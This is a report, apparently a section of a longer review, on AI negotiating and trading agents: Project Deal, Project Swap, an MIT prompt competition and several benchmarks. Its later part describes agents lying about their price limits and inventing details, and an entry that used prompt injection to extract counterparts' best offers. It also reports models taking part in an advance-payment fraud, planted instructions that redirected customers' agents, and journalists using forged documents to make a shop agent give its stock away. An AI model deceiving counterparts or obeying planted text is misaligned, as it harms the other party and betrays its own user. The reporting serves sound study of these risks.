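Each employee first talked with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Everyone had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus whatever the agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

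The agents traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging program. Software chose at random which agent went next, and that agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Offers could take any form, and the agents could not consult the people they traded for. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, including the sale of one employee's 19 ping-pong balls. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total.

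Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants did not learn that run A was the real one until after the survey.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons between models, because someone with desirable things to sell was as likely to get Haiku as Opus. But the market was friendly, and the participants were coworkers who had volunteered. Both models also come from the same company, so comparing them can't test Liang and Xu's argument that a model's maker can matter more than its strength.

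### More deals at better prices

The table shows how much better or worse Opus users did than Haiku users. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference to how users did.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price as seller, same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
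| Price as buyer, same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a large difference, since participants averaged 5.4 deals in run A. The estimate uses only people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and compares each person's results across the two, so a person's popular items or clever instructions can't explain the difference.

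The price estimates also compare each item with itself, using the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. Opus moved the price by about a fifth of the $12 median. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by 23 cents.

Among 44 items that Haiku sold in one mixed run and Opus in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). The gap was much larger for a broken folding bicycle, which sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. In a transcript from an all-Opus market, the buyer's agent revealed that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

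Some of the advantage came from the opening price, as it seemed to for o3 in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35.

Anthropic also gives raw average prices. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the same-item estimate for the buyer's model. But the two averages cover different goods, and Haiku buyers may have bought more of the expensive ones. If a $65 bicycle replaced one of ten $15 sales, the average would rise from $15 to $20 even if nobody bargained any worse.

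The same-item estimates also have a weakness, because which deals went through was not random. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate how well they haggled. Sellers would still earn more, but the extra money would come from finding those buyers.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made much less difference than which model it ran on. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more, a difference well within chance. People chose their own instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between models. Instructions did matter, however, in an open competition between negotiating prompts.

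### Did the stronger model create value?

The bicycle changes hands whether the price is $38 or $65, so the extra $27 is only a transfer from the buyer to the seller. The price effects therefore measure value claiming. The extra deals might reflect value creation, because both people are better off when a plush dog goes from someone who wants to get rid of it to someone who wants it.

The average participant in run A made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Over that many trades, Opus's better prices would be worth roughly $14 to its user, all of it at other people's expense. The two extra deals would be worth more only if the user gained more than about $7 from each.

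However, the extra deals Opus users made may not have added to the market's total. Suppose an Opus agent and a Haiku agent are each selling a lamp, and only one person wants a lamp. If the Opus agent gets the sale, its user has one more deal than the Haiku user, but the market still has only one deal. Comparing the total number of deals in all-Opus and mixed markets would be more informative. The four runs produced 782 transactions, and run A's 186 was slightly below average. The all-Opus markets therefore made more deals than the mixed ones only if run D produced more than 205. Even then, the evidence would be weak because there were only two markets of each kind.

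A count of deals also doesn't distinguish good purchases from bad ones. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, and a second one would be worth little to most people. Measuring the joint surplus would require the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum price for every item. Anthropic asked sellers for their minimums, but buyers could hardly have set maximums in advance for items as unexpected as 19 ping-pong balls. The study therefore can't show whether the stronger model left the whole group better off.

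### Did people notice?

For the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs without saying which models had produced them. Of the 69 participants, 61 began the survey and 52 finished it. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had an Opus agent in one mixed run and a Haiku agent in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

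Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with weaker agents might not realize they are worse off. The ranking alone is weak evidence for that. Seventeen of the 28 people ranked Opus higher. With so small a sample, at least 20 would have had to choose the same model for the result to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

The average fairness rating may also be misleading. If the scale ran from buyer to seller, the effects of high prices when Opus sold and low prices when it bought would cancel out. Some people may also have noticed the prices but cared less about a few dollars than about whether they got the snowboard.

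In ordinary use, though, people would have even less chance of noticing a weak agent, because they would see only one outcome, while these participants could compare four. The owner of the bicycle would know that it had sold for $38 and have no reason to suspect that $65 was possible. People who can't see what a weak agent costs them have little reason to pay for a better one. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for an agent like theirs, 46% said yes.

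Better agents could still narrow some gaps between people. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, cites Michelle Vaccaro, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School. She says a capable agent could bargain well for people who have no time to learn how and no money to hire someone. But if the people with the most resources are the main users of the strongest agents, their advantage would grow.

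### Five minutes to learn someone's taste

The duplicate snowboard resulted from the agent's lack of knowledge, not from poor haggling. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published that September, studied this problem more directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books to one another and negotiated trades, with the aim of getting everyone a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic score how well the agent had represented them.

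After a five-minute chat, the agents' own rankings of ten books agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs. An agent typically put about 27 of the 45 pairs in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but it is still much closer to chance than to full agreement.

Such errors can spoil trades even between perfect negotiators. Suppose two people would each prefer the other's book, and each agent has a 61% chance of correctly judging which book its own user prefers. If their errors are independent, both agents favor the swap only 37% of the time. If each person would rather keep their own book, both agents wrongly favor the swap 15% of the time. Better bargaining skills wouldn't help, because an agent that misjudged its user's preference would still be bargaining for the wrong book.

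The 61% figure weights all mistakes equally, but the loss depends on which pairs the agents got wrong. Mixing up someone's fourth and fifth choices does little harm, while mixing up the first and the tenth could ruin the trade.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well but that the market still fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Most bargaining tests can't detect this shortfall because the researchers tell each agent how much its side values each outcome.

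Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This evidence is stronger than Project Deal's, where people chose their own instructions and Anthropic ran each kind of market only twice.

Instructions did have some effect. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Colleagues swapping books might approve of that, but someone selling a car probably would not want their agent to accept a worse deal for other people's benefit.

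An agent could also fill gaps in its knowledge by asking its user. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and that it has sought advice from law firms on how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair. Anthropic declined to comment. More questions would mean fewer unwanted purchases but would take up some of the time that people hoped to save.

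In Project Deal, agents sometimes filled gaps with invented details. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one apologized for a late reply and blamed a recent house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person online. Nobody lost money over it, but a false statement about a used car's condition could be costly.

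### Costly errors in a simulated shop

Agents can also mishandle facts they have. *The Automated but Risky Game*, from June 2025, simulated a consumer market in which nine models, all older than the two in Project Deal, negotiated prices for real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost and only the buyer was told its budget. The buyer spoke first, and talks could last up to 30 rounds.

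Each buyer had one of five budgets. For a camera that retails at $1,000 and costs the shop $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $700 there is nothing to gain from a deal, and at $560 the right result is no deal.

To estimate how much a user loses by relying on a weak agent, the researchers paired DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in their test, with three weaker models. The table uses 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

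| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment, compared with R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

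The paper describes the last three figures as lost earnings, but they are drops in revenue, so profit falls by a larger percentage. With these average discounts, the $1,000 camera would sell for $939 between two R1 agents and about $826 if GPT-3.5 were the seller. The shop's profit would fall by almost half, from $239 to $126.

Weak buyers seem to lose much less than weak sellers, whereas in Project Deal the effects on the two roles were nearly equal. One reason may be that the retail price acts as a ceiling. Two R1 agents settle at about 94% of it, so a buyer that got no discount would pay only 6.5% more. The used goods that employees traded in Project Deal had no official price.

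These percentages also leave out failed talks. o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, but its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget. It closed more deals than any other model in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, so a high deal rate in one test evidently doesn't always carry over to another.

The next table shows how often buyers went over budget and sellers sold below cost.

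| Model | Over budget | Below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The three weakest models made the most errors overall, but among the others, skill at haggling did not guarantee that a model would follow instructions. For example, o3 went over budget about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. All the violations by buyers occurred when the budget was below the retail price, so people with little money to spare faced the greatest risk.

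Some of these violations may not be real. Another model, GPT-4o, read each conversation to identify the current offer and whether the buyer had accepted it, and it could have misread a vague reply. With the binding commands that Bergemann and colleagues used, o3 almost never accepted a losing deal as a buyer.

Weaker buyers with small budgets also tended to keep haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds. Buyers with large budgets often accepted the first price they could afford, though their instructions were to get the lowest one. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap arises because a small budget rules out small discounts. A buyer with $850, for example, needs at least 15% off the $1,000 camera to stay within its budget.

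Some buyers paid more than the retail price, which arithmetic can't explain. A buyer with a $1,200 budget for the camera could get it elsewhere for $1,000, so paying more is a losing deal even within the budget. Every model sometimes made this mistake except GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models. In the conversations the researchers examined, it often began when the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. The seller then quoted a price close to that figure, and the buyer agreed. The cowboy in Project Deal revealed its $100 budget without being asked, but still got the bicycle for $65.

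## The open competition between written instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on its results. A much larger experiment earlier that year had found that written instructions matter a lot. In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro (then a doctoral student at MIT), Jared Curhan (an MIT professor who studies negotiation) and three colleagues held an open competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The team posted its results that March, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) announced their publication in the journal PNAS. Across 180,098 negotiations, agents with warm instructions did better on average, almost entirely because they closed more deals.

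### One model, hundreds of authors

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 model that did poorly in the supply contracts and in TERMS-Bench. Vaccaro's team chose it partly because the larger GPT-4o would have cost about ten times as much. The team also added a line before each participant's text, telling the agent to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation. In pilot tests, agents followed participants' instructions much more closely when this line was included, so the competition probably gave these instructions more influence than they have in ordinary use.

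In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Participants saw their results and could revise their instructions, and 197 agents entered the final. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, over the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the chair case, a store sold similar chairs for $120 and would buy this one back for $40, so the joint surplus was $80. In the contract cases, agents earned points for several terms that mattered more to one side than to the other.

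The team measured value claiming by an agent's gain over its outside option or, in the contract negotiations, by its points. Each side got 500 points if they failed to agree on a contract. Value creation was the two sides' combined points. A third score came from a questionnaire on how satisfied the other agent was with the outcome and the process, and a fourth was higher for shorter negotiations. To check the questionnaire, the team had an AI agent rate past negotiations from the viewpoint of the people who had taken part. Its 228 ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own.

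GPT-4.5 then rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on two traits, warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and understanding the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example with an extreme opening offer. Instructions could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the final instructions, and these ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is full agreement).

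### More deals, worse terms

The table shows the difference in gains associated with a 60-point difference in each trait, such as a warmth of 80 instead of 20. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Case | Warmth: own gain | Warmth: own gain when a deal closed | Warmth: other side's gain | Dominance: own gain | Dominance: own gain when a deal closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
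| Used table | +$7 | −$7 | +$16 | −$1* | +$1* |
| Used chair | +$4 | −$1* | +$5 | +$4 | +$5 |
| Employment | +134 points | −40 points | +178 points | +31 points* | +34 points |
| Rental | +271 points | −107 points | +390 points | −20 points* | +12 points* |

Warm agents got slightly worse terms but closed enough extra deals to gain overall. Their counterparts gained even more from the warmth.

Warmth also seemed to create value, mainly by making deals more likely to close. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, typically varying by only 2%, and a failed one was worth 1,000. The warmer agents' negotiations produced 406 more joint points on average. Nearly all of that difference came from a deal rate about 12 percentage points higher, since their completed contracts were worth only about 4 points more. The satisfaction scores also mostly reflected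 whether a deal had closed. In completed chair sales, the same difference in warmth raised the counterpart's rating by about 0.01, from an average of 5.7.

This also explains why dominance could raise claiming without raising creation. Dominant instructions had no clear effect on the deal rate in any of the four cases, and completed contracts had almost the same total whoever negotiated them, so dominance could change only how the surplus was divided. The evidence that it did so comes mainly from the chair. Dominance also made negotiations about two messages longer. Long negotiations failed more often, but this may be because talks that are going badly take longer.

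Participants chose their own instructions, so warmth may not have caused all of these differences. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written them more carefully. One entry with zero warmth and zero dominance was only an order to be the worst negotiator possible.

### What the winners wrote

The overall winner, NegoMate, was instructed to write out its goals, its walk-away price, the other side's likely priorities and a plan for concessions before making an offer, and to keep these notes hidden from its counterpart. It earned the most points in the contracts and had the second-highest counterpart satisfaction. GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning mode, so these instructions made it do much of the preparation that newer models do without being prompted.

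An agent called Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It asked about the other side's life and feelings, and used what it learned to get better terms. In one negotiation it sold the chair for $126 by adding a small cushion, although the buyer could have bought a similar chair from the store for $120. The deal left the buyer worse off unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to them.

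The Art of the Deal, an agent with no warmth and a dominance of 100, had instructions to lie, threaten and never show weakness. When selling the chair in a published example, it turned down $120, which would have given it the entire surplus, and held out for $140, so the buyer went to the store instead. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. In an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan says that a party with very poor alternatives may put up with such treatment, so warmth may matter less when power is very unequal.

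Inject+Voss, which came second in value claiming, used prompt injection, text designed to make another model follow it as an instruction. It asked counterparts to list the offers they planned to make, including their best one, and falsely promised that the answer would stay hidden. One buyer listed $120 for the chair, and Inject+Voss accepted that price. Its counterparts' satisfaction was among the lowest in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking.

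### Different people, the same car

In *Agentic Interactions*, released in December 2025, Imas, Lee and Misra, economists at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, looked more closely at the people who write the instructions. They held the model fixed and had participants write instructions for buying and selling a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus depended on their agents' average gain in the two roles, so everyone had the same goal.

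The agents ran on the same model, but the outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated over the same car themselves. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect from the one they had between people.

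The text of the instructions, converted into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, explained 63% of the variation. A long list of numbers can fit past results partly by chance, so the share could be lower for new negotiations. Still, the writers' measured traits evidently left out much of what made instructions effective. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write instructions that serve one's goal "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

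They also tried better models and report that these made little difference. But testing whether a better model makes up for poor instructions would require upgrading only one side's model.

### Instructions compared with models

The chair negotiations allow a rough comparison between changing the instructions and changing the model. With failed talks counted as zero, the worst of the 197 agents gained an average of 12% of the surplus and the best gained 61%. The five models in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, averaged over both roles in the same way, ranged from 38% to 60%.

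However, the extremes exaggerate how much instructions usually matter. The standard deviation among the 197 agents was about 6% of the surplus, so roughly two thirds of them probably gained between 29% and 40%. Replacing one typical participant's instructions with another's would therefore have changed the result less than replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with o3. The two experiments had different opponents and bargaining ranges, so this comparison is only rough. But very bad instructions can reduce an agent's gains more than a weak model does.

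### Why aggression did so little in Project Deal

One simple explanation is that Anthropic had too little data. Aggressive sellers kept a $1 advantage after the adjustment for opening prices, but it would have needed to be roughly $1.80, or 15% of the median price, to count as significant. In the competition, each agent negotiated over the chair 392 times, which was enough to detect a difference of less than 5% of the surplus.

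The adjustment may also hide part of the effect, because opening with a high price is one of the main ways to bargain aggressively. Comparing only sellers with similar opening prices removes whatever aggressive sellers gained that way. But aggressive sellers may have owned more valuable things, in which case some adjustment is necessary.

Claude does not seem to have ignored its instructions. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that Claude adopted the requested tone without gaining a noticeable commercial advantage. But the instructions in Project Deal probably varied less in skill than those in the competition. They came from short interviews, while competition participants could test their tactics in a sandbox, and some wrote detailed plans.

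Aggression is close to what Vaccaro's team called dominance, which also had little effect in the competition, clearly raising an agent's average gain in only one of the four cases. Warmth had a larger effect and, judging by the winner, so did preparation. Anthropic's comparison of aggressive and other instructions does not show whether careful preparation would have helped.

How much warmth helps probably also depends on the strength of the model. In the final, GPT-4o-mini agents closed only 63% to 69% of their deals, so friendliness could save many that would otherwise have failed. Most of the stronger models in TERMS-Bench closed at least 97% of worthwhile deals. If warmth had the same effect on terms for such a model, the agent would lose about 4% of its points in the rental contract and gain almost no extra deals. Nobody has rerun the competition with a stronger model to test this.

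Project Deal's market could have reduced the effect further. An agent in the competition had one counterpart and a fixed outside option. In Project Deal, a buyer who disliked a seller's manner could look at hundreds of other items, and a seller with several interested buyers could get a good price without being pushy.

Strong models can still be sensitive to instructions. Liang and Xu tested nine models, including three flagships, and changed the buyer's share considerably just by changing the patience stated in the instructions. A number that changes how much an agent loses by waiting may influence it more than a request to be tough.

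### One prompt for every model

Researchers who compare models usually give them all the same instructions, which may favor some models over others. Suppose a weak model gets 30% of the surplus with a short prompt and 45% with one that makes it prepare, while a strong reasoning model gets 50% and 52%. The gap between them would be 20 points with the first prompt and 7 with the second. Both results would be correct, but neither would show how much capability matters in general.

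When an optimizer rewrote GPT-5's instructions in TERMS-Bench, the model's score rose by 0.10, about the same as the gap between the first and tenth models in the main ranking. Other models might have gained more or less from instructions written for them. The best entries in Vaccaro's competition might also do worse on another model, since entrants tested them on GPT-4o-mini.

A researcher who writes separate instructions for each model may work harder on those for a favorite. A fairer test would give every model the same number of practice negotiations and attempts to rewrite its instructions, then score it on new cases. Running each model with the common prompt as well would show how much of its result came from its separate instructions.

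## Deception and manipulation between buying and selling agents

In the competition between written instructions, one agent used prompt injection to get buyers to reveal their best offers. Better haggling would not have protected them. An agent that bargains for someone should not deceive the other side, should notice when the other side deceives it, and should keep to its user's instructions when the other side writes text to override them. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the rest. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the weakest models were usually the easiest to manipulate, but among strong models resistance seems to depend more on training than on general capability.

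### Knowing the other side's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents haggle over ten groceries, such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, both agents named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average of the two prices. After six rounds without a deal, both got nothing. Every case had a range of prices acceptable to both sides, and each of the five models negotiated 320 times with a copy of itself.

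Each agent knew its own reservation price. The four conditions differed in who also knew the other side's: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that didn't know the other's price knew only a range for it. A rice buyer, for example, knew that the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10.

A judge model, GPT-5.2, then read each conversation with access to both agents' true limits. It scored each agent's honesty from 0 (lying outright about its limit) to 4 (helping the other side even to its own disadvantage). An agent that keeps quiet about its limit gets a 2. It also scored credulity from 0 (ignoring or questioning everything the other side says) to 4 (trusting the other side completely).

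In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller offered an item at $1.95 and called this a fair price, although its minimum, which the buyer did not know, was $1.29. "Fair" has no exact meaning here, so the claim is hard to call a lie, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the seller had little room to go lower. In a sale of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose minimum was $1.32 falsely said it could not go below $2.30.

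The table covers the two conditions in which only one side knew both limits. Shares count failed talks as zero.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 28.7% | 1.02 | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28.1% | 1.01 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 32.7% | 1.16 | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 40.8% | 1.26 | 33.4% |
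| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 41.7% | 1.23 | 34.5% |

Every model misled its counterpart when only it knew the other side's limit, but it still got less than half of the surplus. In theory, the informed side should get most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side conceded toward it. The results from the other conditions fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the surplus almost evenly when both sides or neither knew the other's limit, as if knowing the limit made an agent ask for less.

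In TERMS-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5 took 97% of the surplus once it knew its opponent's limit, but that opponent was an easily exploited program. The grocery agents also had personas, and the rice seller's persona included the goal of making only a modest profit.

These results don't show that lying is useless, because all the informed agents misled to some degree and there was no honest group to compare them with. The bread seller got its $2.30, or 74% of the surplus. The five models' average payoffs were nearly identical, but self-play makes that almost inevitable. A better test would tell some copies of a model to be truthful and have them bargain with the same opponents as the other copies.

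The credulity scores also predict poorly who loses money. Uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69, which is slightly trusting, yet still got the larger share. When neither side knew the other's limit, scores fell to between 1.44 and 2.05. Agents were therefore most trusting when only their counterpart knew the other side's limit, perhaps because their instructions did not warn them of this advantage.

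Honesty did not clearly rise or fall with capability. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average score, 1.11, while GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both scored about 1.36. The two Claude models ran without extended reasoning and the other three ran with it, so differences between makers may partly reflect that setting.

### Training for gain

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using its own share of the surplus as the reward. They used two reinforcement learning methods and trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or one model in both roles.

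Training the buyer alone moved the price in its favor by about 45% of the surplus in the condition it had practiced, and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. Training the seller alone moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method, and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72. The agents learned to lie because they were rewarded for profit, though no one rewarded the lying itself, much as the cologne buyer trained by Liu and colleagues learned to bluff about its budget.

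With one of the methods, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit. For example, if the seller's minimum for a bag of rice is $1 and the buyer's maximum is $2, that average corresponds to a price of about $2.025, so the buyer loses about 2.5 cents. The deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

Training did not make the model a better talker. In one sale of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. The trained seller asked for $7 with a bland message about a fair price that benefits both parties, and they settled at $6.50, 33 cents over the limit. Under these rules a buyer can exceed its limit only by bidding above it, so a program that blocked such bids would have prevented the loss, but it would not have stopped the seller from pushing the price up to the limit.

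When a model trained in both roles played both sides, prices mostly favored the seller and fewer deals closed. In the condition where only the buyer knew both limits, one version raised the seller's gain by 15% of the available surplus and cut the buyer's by 22%, so their combined gain fell from 90% to 83%. The largest drop in combined gain, 14 points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. These results come from a single small model with reasoning turned off, and a stronger buyer might have resisted better.

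### Sellers with something to hide

A hidden fault lowers what an item is worth to the buyer, unlike a bluff about one's limit. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a car seller knew of a serious transmission problem and was told to get the highest price regardless of fairness. All the seller models withheld the problem when it threatened their goal. Sellers got higher prices when no deception detector was in use, so concealment seems to have raised prices here. Larger models were not consistently more deceptive.

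Asking agents to be honest may not be enough to prevent deception. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had agents write product listings in a competitive market. Despite an instruction to be honest, the agents invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. They invented far fewer features when customer complaints lowered their ratings and sales and a reminder prompted them to reconsider the cause of the drop.

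A seller's agent can also face the opposite problem, where its user wants it to be dishonest. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, told ten models, most of them recent, to act as the seller in a common advance-payment fraud. The instructions didn't use the word "scam". Each model also played the buyer in its own conversations. The buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200 conversations. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 took payment in 25 of 120, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro in 90 and Kimi K3 in 99.

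Opus seldom refused outright. In 88 conversations it stayed in its role but, to be fair to the buyer, broke its user's instructions and let the buyer pay on delivery. A test that counted only refusals would have missed these cases. In 133 conversations, the seller recognized the possible scam and took the money anyway. Squire found that these sellers usually reasoned about their own good intentions rather than the buyer's risk.

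The buyers' instructions mattered even more. Three kinds of buyer, including one that disliked paying in advance, paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller agreed to take part. A buyer that wanted evidence of the seller's identity paid in only 21%, although some sellers persuaded it to pay by inventing an identity.

A model's honesty in one setting is weak evidence of its honesty in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found no stable tendency for a model to manipulate across tasks. In *DecepEval* (2026), pressure and incentives increased deception in all kinds of tasks, even among models that rarely deceived without them. More deception did not always bring better results. Bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived by default, and explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages more deceptive but did not help it win more bids.

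### False claims in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) tested how customers' agents respond to manipulation by businesses. In a simulated market, these agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, wrote six versions of a business's description. One was honest, and the others used false credentials, false popularity, frightening claims about competitors, or one of two planted instructions. The milder instruction told agents to choose the business, and the stronger one used an invented emergency to keep them away from its rivals.

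| Customer's model | False claims and fear | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger one |
| GPT-4o | Moved some payments | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Moved many payments | Often redirected all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Moved many payments | Often redirected all payments |

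The stronger models resisted manipulation better, and planted instructions did more damage than ordinary persuasion. Qwen3-14B sent few payments to manipulative businesses, but this does not show that it resisted them, because it was so bad at completing purchases that it paid hardly anyone.

Even models that resisted false claims tended to choose the first offer they received. All the models chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model in the table, always did so in some settings. In those settings, a business could win the model's order by replying first, without making any false claims.

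### The newsroom shop

A month later, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave away the stock of a snack shop that Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had installed in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent running the shop, named Claudius, ordered goods, set prices and chatted with customers. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which To Vima republished, describes what happened.

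The first version ran on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people could write to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. After another cited an invented company rule, the agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

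The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Then a journalist presented forged documents in which the company's board suspended the manager's authority and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed and accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Unlike a fixed business description in a simulation, the journalists could spend days trying different tactics and adjusting to the agent's reactions. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as the long conversations filled its context window, the text a model can consider at once. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the one its customers use.

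Earlier trials in Anthropic's offices suggest that agents' business skill improved faster than their resistance to manipulation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools made an agent-run shop much better at finding goods and pricing them for a profit when customers acted in good faith, but staff could still manipulate it. The company suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice. The manager agent offered little protection because it ran on the same underlying model. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied.

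### Persuasion and planted instructions

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in November 2026. The agents managed a user's payments and accounts while GPT-5.4 played an impostor who tried to get money or private information. The impostor used persuasion alone in one condition and also planted instructions in its messages in the other. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in the 160 Chinese-language tasks.

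| Agent | Persuasion alone | With planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
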